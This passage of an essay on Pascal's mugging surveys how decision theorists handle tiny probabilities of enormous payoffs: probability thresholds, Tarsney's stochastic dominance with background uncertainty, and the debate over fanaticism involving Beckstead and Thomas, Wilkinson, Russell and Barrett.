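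No choice of *t* excludes only the absurd gambles. An agent with unbounded utility and Monton's threshold will still give up any finite good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough reward. The mugger therefore needs only a little evidence to get past the threshold. Suppose he correctly calls three coin tosses, which an Operator could do every time and a liar would do by luck one time in eight. Pascal's credence rises to 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, just above the threshold, and the value of the offer of 10¹⁸ happy days jumps from zero to 800 utils. A vague threshold, which Kosonen mentions as a partial remedy, would make the jump less abrupt but would not prevent it.

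Another proposal replaces the probability threshold with knowledge. The agent ignores whatever it knows will not happen, and it may know that the mugger will not deliver. Kosonen objects that evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose one lottery ticket pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers out of seven, and another pays a fortune for all seven. The agent knows that the fortune ticket will lose, but doesn't know that the modest ticket will. If it learned that it had at least five numbers right, it would no longer know that the fortune ticket will lose, and would swap its winning modest ticket for it. Before learning this, the agent regards the fortune ticket as worthless, so it will pay to avoid being offered the swap.

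Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* justifies ignoring small probabilities differently. Our evidence is usually too imprecise to give very improbable outcomes a determinate probability, so we sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero. The cut-off then depends on the quality of the evidence rather than on taste. This argument applies well to the mugging, since few people could defend giving the mugger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ rather than 10⁻¹⁹.

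### A rule without a threshold

Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket because it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay at least $2. This is true even though the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

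Almost all decision theorists agree that one should avoid dominated options. Tarsney's proposal is radical because it requires nothing else, which at first seems far too permissive. Someone following it could choose a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand, because the first option offers a better chance of saving anyone.

Tarsney answers that real choices have a background. An agent that cares about the total value in the world is unsure how much there is already, apart from anything it does now. Suppose it can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Without a background, neither option dominates. Now add the uncertain background and pick any target for the total, measured in lives:

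- The gamble meets a target that the agent would otherwise have missed if the background is up to two lives short and the gamble succeeds.
- The gamble misses a target that the agent would otherwise have met if the background exceeds it by less than one life and the gamble fails.
- Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble dominates if, for every target, the background is more likely to lie in the two-life range below it than in the one-life range above it.

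If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, a range twice as wide contains about twice the probability. Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, which is shaped like two exponential curves back to back, with a 95 per cent chance that the background is within 500 lives of the middle. For a target in the middle, the gamble adds 0.30 percentage points to the chance of reaching it and takes away 0.15. The ratio is lowest for low targets, where the curve is rising, but even there the wider range contains 1.98 times as much probability. The gamble therefore dominates, and the agent must take it.

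For this distribution, one can work out exactly when an option dominates doing nothing. Let it gain *G* with probability *p* and lose *c* with probability *q*, and let ρ be the scale of the distribution, here about 167 lives. The option dominates if:

*p* > *q* × (e^(*c*/ρ) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−*G*/ρ))

With a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, the gamble needs these chances of success:

| Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for a positive expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
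|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2 million | 0.000025% | 0.30% |

For the moderate gamble, the two rules give nearly the same result. For the others, the chance needed for dominance stops falling, because increasing *G* barely changes the formula's result once *G* is much larger than ρ. If the chance is below 0.30 per cent, the agent may accept or decline the gamble.

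### What the background must be like

For the mugger's offer, *c* is the one happy day that the wallet is worth, and *G* is enormous. The formula then reduces to a simple condition. Dominance requires Pascal to pay only if his credence is above about 1/ρ, with ρ measured in days, whatever the mugger promises. The answer therefore depends on how uncertain Pascal is about the background. The table measures this by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution, and counts 20,000 days to a life:

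| Background | Interquartile range | Credence above which he must pay | Pascal, at 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own future happiness | about 14,000 days | 10⁻⁴ | may refuse |
| Everyone's happiness | 10⁹ lives | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | may refuse |
| Everyone's happiness | 10¹² lives | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | must pay |

Tarsney thinks the range of our uncertainty about the total value in the universe should be at least about 10⁹ lives and perhaps far more. An altruistic Pascal who was uncertain enough would therefore have to hand over his wallet. Tarsney accepts such results. If a gamble that looks absurd turns out to dominate, he says, we have discovered a much better argument for taking it than we had before. In his example, a donor can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. Lowering the chance of catastrophe probably dominates if the range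 is well above 10¹¹ lives. If the donor could lower that chance by only 10⁻³⁰, saving the 100 lives would probably be permissible.

This cut-off has advantages over a discounting threshold. It follows from the price and the agent's uncertainty, so nobody has to choose it. It also gives the same answer when the offer is repeated. Paying six muggers multiplies both the cost and the chance of success by six, so if Pascal may refuse one mugger, he may refuse six. And his credence that a mugger will deliver need not shrink in proportion to the size of the promise, as long as it ends up below the cut-off.

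The results assume that the background adds to whatever the option produces and is independent of both the agent's choice and its outcome. Independence is doubtful in the mugging, because if the man really is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, the world probably contains much more than Pascal thought, and perhaps many more happy days.

The distribution also needs large tails, which roughly means that extreme values become improbable no faster than on an exponential curve. A normal distribution's tails are too small. With a standard deviation of 167 lives, the even gamble on two lives is no longer more likely to reach a target if the target is more than about 80 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of a background that low is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, yet it is enough to prevent dominance, which is odd for a rule meant to let agents ignore tiny probabilities.

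Tarsney gives three reasons to expect large tails. First, thin tails would make the agent enormously more confident in one total than in another almost identical one, without evidence for the difference. Second, uncertainty about the size of the universe suggests large tails, since under one prior used by cosmologists the probability of a volume *V* falls only as *V* to the power −5/3. Third, an agent unsure which distribution is correct must average them, and the heaviest tail dominates that average at extreme values. This last reason is especially strong for an agent that follows Regularity, because it rules nothing out. But such an agent also has some credence in an infinite universe, a case that Tarsney leaves largely open.

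Tarsney uses a story to explain how distant galaxies could determine whether someone should take a risk on Earth. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable, and he might choose the 100 years because they are guaranteed. But if a box will also give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000, neither option guarantees him anything. His chance of at least 100 happy years in total is then 50 per cent if he plays safe and 50.2 per cent if he gambles, and gambling also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. He has lost his reason for playing safe, even though the box doesn't change what either option adds.

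### Ideal and limited agents

An ideal Bayesian agent maximises expected utility by definition, so it cannot ignore small probabilities. We could change the definition, but the best reasons for ignoring small probabilities apply to limited agents. A person has little time to think about remote possibilities and can't tell 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻¹⁹, so rounding both down to zero may prevent more mistakes than it causes. The ideal agent has neither limitation. If it rounded down, it would gain nothing and would sometimes accept a loss to restrict its own later choices.

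The ideal agent, by contrast, already avoids dominated options. If its utility rises with total value and its expected utilities are finite, a dominating option always has the higher expected utility, even if the agent's utility has a low upper bound. So with enough background uncertainty, agents with very different utility functions must make the same choice about most ordinary gambles, and that choice is nearly always the option with the higher expected value.

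If Pascal's credence is below the cut-off, neither paying nor refusing is dominated, so Tarsney's rule permits both and the choice depends on his utility function. He should refuse if that function has a suitable ceiling, but should still pay if it is the one Bostrom gave him.

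## Must every rule accept some absurd trade?

If Pascal's utility has a low ceiling, he keeps his wallet but turns down some excellent gambles. If he ignores probabilities below a threshold, he keeps it only until the mugger calls a few coin tosses correctly. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that some flaw of this sort is unavoidable, because every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

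### The devil's tickets

They begin with a deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 chance of giving you 10 years. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a chance of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a chance of 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by a tenth of a per cent. The devil talks fast, and within an hour you have made 50,000 swaps:

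| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶⁸²³ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

After 36,823 swaps, your ticket has the same chance of working as Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. After 50,000, you will almost certainly die that night. Yet it is hard to say which swap you should have refused. Each one multiplied your expected years of life by 9.99, and turning down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 per cent cut in your chances seems absurdly cautious. If you would refuse anyway, the devil can offer smaller cuts and larger prizes.

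### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas define the three features as follows:

- A theory is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- A theory is *timid* if, however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
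- A theory is *non-transitive* if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

Most other philosophers call recklessness *fanaticism*.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, then on some standard of what counts as slight, a large enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. The devil can start from a sure payoff and lower the probability in slight steps, each time raising the prize enough to make the new gamble better than the last. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure payoff, and since the devil can go down to any probability above zero, the theory is reckless. He cannot get stuck above some probability, such as 10 per cent, because once he is close enough to it, one slight drop takes him there and another takes him below it.

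The same proof works for harms, such as the deaths Yudkowsky's mugger threatens. An agent that is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger number. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad an outcome can be especially hard to defend, since another year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad when many others have come before it.

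An ideal Bayesian agent must have transitive preferences, because it ranks every gamble by a single number. It is timid if its utility function has an upper bound and fanatical if it doesn't. Without a bound, for any probability *p*, some payoff has more than 1/*p* times the utility of the sure one, so the agent prefers the gamble.

The Pascal whose utility for *x* happy days is *x*/(*x* + 10⁶) accepts the devil's first seven swaps, which give him a 99.3 per cent chance of ten million happy years. He refuses the eighth, however large the prize, because it would cut his chances by 0.1 per cent and the utility of ten million years is already within 0.03 per cent of his maximum. He also refuses Bostrom's mugger. Bostrom's Pascal, whose utility is unbounded, accepts all 50,000 swaps and hands over his wallet.

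An agent that ignores probabilities below Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion is also timid, because at some point no prize could persuade it to make one more swap. But it reaches that point only after about 35,200 swaps, and by then it has traded a sure year of life for almost no chance of getting anything.

A non-transitive agent could accept every swap and still prefer the original ticket to the last one. It could also refuse Bostrom's mugger when he makes his whole offer at once. But the devil could take it through all the swaps, charge it a fee to get the original ticket back, and start again. Unlike the mugging, this is a money pump.

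### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You can give $2,000 to a charity that is certain to save one person from malaria with it. Or you can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might make it possible to run blissful minds forever, but the chance that your gift makes the difference could be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A fanatic funds the research if enough lives are at stake.

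Wilkinson agrees that this seems wrong, but he doubts that our intuitions about small chances are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In other experiments, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people wrongly treat 1 per cent as zero, their feeling that a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should count for nothing may be the same mistake.

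He then argues that denying fanaticism has worse consequences. One argument, a version of the devil's sequence, depends on the intuition that a big enough prize always makes up for a slight extra risk. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) point out in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that an opponent can reject that intuition. Another argument is that a non-fanatic must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or rank two gambles differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same number.

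His most persuasive argument adapts an objection to *averageism*, the view that a world's value depends on the average well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because even a happy child lowers the average if the Egyptians were happy enough. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit thought this absurd, since nothing we do now affects the Egyptians.

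Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, explains why a non-fanatic has the same problem. Suppose an agent cares about the total number of happy lives, *x*, and gives it a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1,000). It can choose scheme A, which has a 49.9 per cent chance of creating a googol happy lives, or scheme B, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of creating a million. It is also unsure whether a million people once lived happily beside the Nile, and as it happens, they did so in exactly the cases where A would succeed:

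| | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives created by A | a googol | 0 | 0 |
| Lives created by B | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Happy lives in Egypt | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total with A | a googol and 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total with B | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

If the agent leaves out Egypt, it chooses A, which has a far better chance of creating far more lives. But once it counts the Egyptians, the total has a 50 per cent chance of reaching at least a million lives under B and a 49.9 per cent chance under A. A million lives already have a utility of 0.999, so B has an expected utility of 0.4995, while A's cannot exceed 0.499. The agent therefore chooses B. It gives up an almost even chance of creating a googol lives for a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a million, because of people who died thousands of years ago, whom neither scheme affects.

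One can build such a case for any non-fanatic with transitive preferences. Transitivity means that, somewhere in the devil's sequence, such an agent must refuse to trade a slightly higher chance of a smaller prize for a slightly lower chance of a larger one, no matter how large that prize is. The table divides that choice into a local part, where A is plainly better, and a distant part that is the same whatever the agent does. The argument also uses stochastic dominance to rank A above B, and *separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options does not change which is better.

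### Two halves of a St. Petersburg game

Separability is also a problem for fanatics. Russell and Zachary Goodsell each adapted a 2009 proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane to show that separability and stochastic dominance together contradict fanaticism.

Wilkinson retells the proof with a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Option H is to play the game only if a separate coin lands heads, and option T is to play it only if that coin lands tails. If the game isn't played, no lives are created. H and T have the same chance of creating any given number of lives, so they are equally good.

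Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains exactly as many happy lives as H would create. If the agent chooses H and the coin lands heads, the galaxy doubles the result, and if it lands tails, there are no lives anywhere. If the agent chooses T, one play of the game always counts, either here or in the galaxy:

| Total happy lives | Chance with H | Chance with T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
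| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … |

T is now clearly better, because it replaces a 1/2 chance of nobody with a 1/2 chance of two happy lives and changes nothing else. But separability implies that H and T are still equally good, since the galaxy is the same whichever the agent chooses. A fanatic cannot avoid the problem by denying that such a game could be worth playing, because fanaticism implies that some game of this kind is better than each of its prizes.

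Separability and stochastic dominance therefore imply that fanaticism is false, even though the earlier argument used them, together with transitivity, to derive it. Wilkinson accepts that this version of the argument is unsound, but maintains that a more careful one avoids the objection and is still compelling. One could, for instance, apply separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the Egyptian example requires.

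Russell agrees that restricted principles can support fanaticism, but he calls the situation unstable because the general principles behind them count against fanaticism. The restriction looks hard to justify. We were supposed to ignore the Egyptians because nothing we do affects them, and that is true however many outcomes a gamble has. So the fanatic's choices also depend on unaffected lives, though only in stranger cases, and the Egyptian example is weaker evidence for fanaticism than it first appears.

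Russell makes the same complaint about another of Wilkinson's arguments, in which a non-fanatic rejects a gamble that it knows it would accept if it learned more. An agent with unbounded utility can also be in that position, like the holder of the St. Petersburg ticket who gave up utility to avoid hearing the result. Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true, and that all the consistent views "are very strange".

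### A cycle for the anti-fanatic

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) examines the opposite view. Anti-fanatics think rationality requires an agent to prefer some sure goods to any good, however great, at a small enough probability.

Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely offer a choice between certainty and a tiny chance. If you stay at home on election day, your candidate still has some chance of winning, and voting would raise that chance only very slightly. Someone who thinks it fanatical to give up a great deal for a one in a billion chance of a huge benefit will presumably object just as much to making the same sacrifice to raise the chance from 50 per cent to 50.0000001 per cent. Tarsney therefore considers a general anti-fanatic, who always prefers some sure improvement to any small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes and their starting probabilities.

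The general anti-fanatic cannot accept all of three very modest principles:

- Every outcome could be at least a little better.
- A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.
- Preferences never run in a circle.

To see why, suppose the agent always prefers one extra happy year for certain to any shift in probability of 25 per cent or less. A wheel has four equally likely results, and the numbers show how many happy years the agent gets from each plan:

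| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Plan 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Plan 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each plan adds a year to every result of the previous plan and then takes five years from one of them. The loss has only a 25 per cent chance of happening, so the agent prefers each plan to the one before. But Plan 4 gives it four years for certain and Plan 0 gives it five, so it must also prefer Plan 0 to Plan 4, and its preferences form a circle. Nobody holds this view with a limit of 25 per cent, but the argument works for any limit. For an agent that ignored shifts smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, the table would need a quadrillion results.

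This affects the usual ways of refusing the mugger, including bounded utility. Agents with bounded utility have no circular preferences, and if their utility always rises with the value of the outcome, they also accept the other two principles. They must then sometimes give up a large sure improvement for a tiny shift in probability. Suppose the Pascal with the utility function *x*/(*x* + 10⁶) is almost certain to get 10¹⁸ happy days, but has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of getting none. If he valued every day equally, he would give up 100 days to remove that risk. With his ceiling, he would give up about 10¹⁴ days, or more than 270 billion years. Losing those days would barely lower his utility, while getting none would remove nearly all of it. The ceiling protects him from Bostrom's mugger because he starts near the bottom of his scale. If he started nearer the top, a mugger could take far more from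 him by selling him insurance.

Tarsney describes two theories for people who want to remain general anti-fanatics. The first is *compact expected utility*, in which utility reaches its ceiling instead of approaching it without ever getting there. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long and happy lives might have the same utility. The agent then gives up the principle that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, because it is indifferent between outcomes that reach the ceiling. Tarsney finds this implausible.

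The second theory is *quantile discounting*. The agent lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. If the long shot is better over only a tiny range of percentiles, and the safe option is better over a large enough range, the agent chooses the safe option, however much better the long shot is within its range. This follows the anti-fanatic's intuition closely, so it leads the agent all the way down the table to Plan 4. The agent's preferences run in a circle, though if the threshold for a "tiny" range is small enough, the circle is so long that nobody is likely to exploit it.

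### Leaving the question open

Tarsney prefers a middle position, *permissivism*, on which rationality neither requires nor forbids taking the long shot. In his preferred version, the agent's preferences can be incomplete, so it may have no preference between a safe option and a long shot without thinking them equally good. An agent that thought them equally good would prefer whichever one had a penny added to it, but an agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference.

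Tarsney suggests that such an agent can avoid ending up with Plan 4 by treating each choice as a commitment. At first, its only preference among the plans is for Plan 0 over Plan 4. If it swaps Plan 0 for Plan 1, it adopts the view that Plan 1 is at least as good, and it does the same when it moves to Plan 2 and then Plan 3. It then regards Plan 3 as at least as good as Plan 0, which it prefers to Plan 4, so it refuses the swap to Plan 4. The agent can act like an anti-fanatic for a long time and still avoid a sure loss.

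If Pascal's preferences were incomplete, he could keep his wallet without capping utility or ignoring any probability. But no rule would require him to keep it, and he would be equally free to pay. An ideal Bayesian agent cannot leave the question open, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition requires it to compare any two gambles.

Tarsney proves that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must favour the tiny shift in probability in at least one case, if it also accepts that every outcome could be better and that sure improvements are improvements. In the table, if the agent never preferred a plan to the next one, it would have to rank Plan 4 at least as high as Plan 0. Such an agent need not be fanatical, since an agent with bounded utility satisfies all these conditions. But an ideal Bayesian agent whose utility always rises with the value of the outcome will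 accept some trade of the kind that anti-fanatics consider absurd.

### Barrett's case for moderation

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that none of the arguments for fanaticism gives us much reason to accept it. In his Long-Shot Utopia case, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research on a mythical substance, with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has the same expected value as creating a billion lives, but Barrett would save the thousand. In reply to Wilkinson's point about unreliable intuitions, he says his own conviction has grown stronger with reflection. A fanatical agent must prefer some gambles to every prize they offer and, on modest further assumptions, any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. In practice, such an agent would spend its life looking for slight differences in the chance of infinite rewards.

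His defence is that some arguments for fanaticism count only against certain ways of avoiding it, while others are a problem for everyone, including fanatics. The dispute over separability seems to be of the second kind, since both sides end up letting unaffected lives influence their choices.

Barrett doesn't think a ceiling on utility is the right kind of moderation. If the research had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would clearly be the better choice. But in a world that already contained enough happy lives, an agent near its ceiling might still save the thousand, because neither option could add much utility and saving them is certain to succeed.

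He also finds a weakness in Tail Discounting, under which the agent cuts off a small probability at each end of the range of outcomes. Suppose Long-Shot Utopia also includes a 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the agent does. Funding the research raises that chance from 0.01 to 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁸. The total is too large to cut off, so the agent counts the 10²⁷ lives in full, and the extra 10⁻¹⁸ again outweighs a thousand lives. A mugger could do the same by telling Pascal that he already has a fair chance of paradise and offering to improve it slightly.

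Barrett is most attracted to *difference-making discounting*. In every possible case, the agent subtracts the value of what would happen anyway from the value of each option's outcome, and then ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. The research has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making any difference, whatever the chance that the 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway, so the agent ignores that chance and saves the thousand lives.

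This rule gives the intuitive answer in both versions of the case, but it does not avoid Tarsney's circle. Suppose an agent treats its current plan as what would happen anyway, and faces a table with so many columns that the probability of each result falls below the agent's threshold. Each swap then almost certainly brings a small gain, with a negligible chance of a large loss. The agent accepts every swap and ends up worse off for certain. Barrett says his defence of moderation does not depend on this particular rule, but any rule that captures the intuition in its general form has the same difficulty.

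### Can a fanatic refuse the mugger?

Fanaticism implies that, for any fixed probability, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. This does not by itself commit an agent to paying the mugger, because the promised payoff must still be large enough after the agent has adjusted its credence to the size of the promise.

Suppose an agent values every happy day equally, and its credence in the mugger's promise follows the first formula that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal offered, which shrinks about as fast as the promise grows. If a lottery it trusts offers a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days, the agent will give up as many as 100 days for a ticket. But no promise from the mugger is large enough to win its wallet. It is a fanatic about gambles and a sceptic about muggers. (For its expected utilities to be finite, its credences in rewards that nobody has promised must fall faster than this.)

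An agent who rejects fanaticism may still pay Bostrom's mugger. A Pascal whose utility has a very high upper bound, for example, is timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition but still pays. A fanatical agent is certain to pay only if his credence in the mugger's promise stays above some fixed positive level as the promised reward grows, as it does for Bostrom's Pascal.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent is unsure whether to be a fanatic and handles this uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility, then any credence at all in a reckless theory makes it reckless. Suppose Pascal is 99 per cent confident that happiness has a ceiling and 1 per cent confident that every day counts equally, and that he can measure value on the same scale under both views. His doubt divides the value of the mugger's offer by 100, but the mugger can make up for this by offering 100 times as much.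 An ideal agent avoids the problem if it is certain of its utilities, but the usual definition of such an agent does not say where those utilities come from.

Kaczmarek thinks that even a committed fanatic may refuse, because a rational agent can ignore outlandish possibilities. His first definition counts a possibility as outlandish if it would force the agent to drastically revise its beliefs about the world, especially about the laws of nature. This definition lets the agent ignore too much. Someone might be evenly divided between two theories of quantum gravity, each of which makes the other look absurd. If a device built in their garage would destroy the world on one theory and do nothing on the other, they clearly shouldn't switch it on.

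Kaczmarek therefore calls a possibility outlandish only if it occurs in none of the pictures of the world that the agent takes seriously. Snow in Los Angeles fits a picture that the agent already accepts, so the agent should bargain with the warlord who promises to release the medicine if it snows there. Rescue by interdimensional magic fits only pictures whose combined credence is almost zero, so Kaczmarek allows the agent to walk away from the shifty man but doesn't say that it must.

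This rule separates the two cases better than a threshold on the probability of each outcome, but it is still a threshold. A mugger who performs a convincing trick can raise the agent's credence in magic until magic is no longer outlandish, and a fanatic must then count the quadrillion lives in full. An ideal Bayesian agent cannot use the rule anyway, because such an agent gives every possibility its proper weight, however strange. If the agent is a fanatic and still refuses to hand over its wallet, it must be because of its credences.
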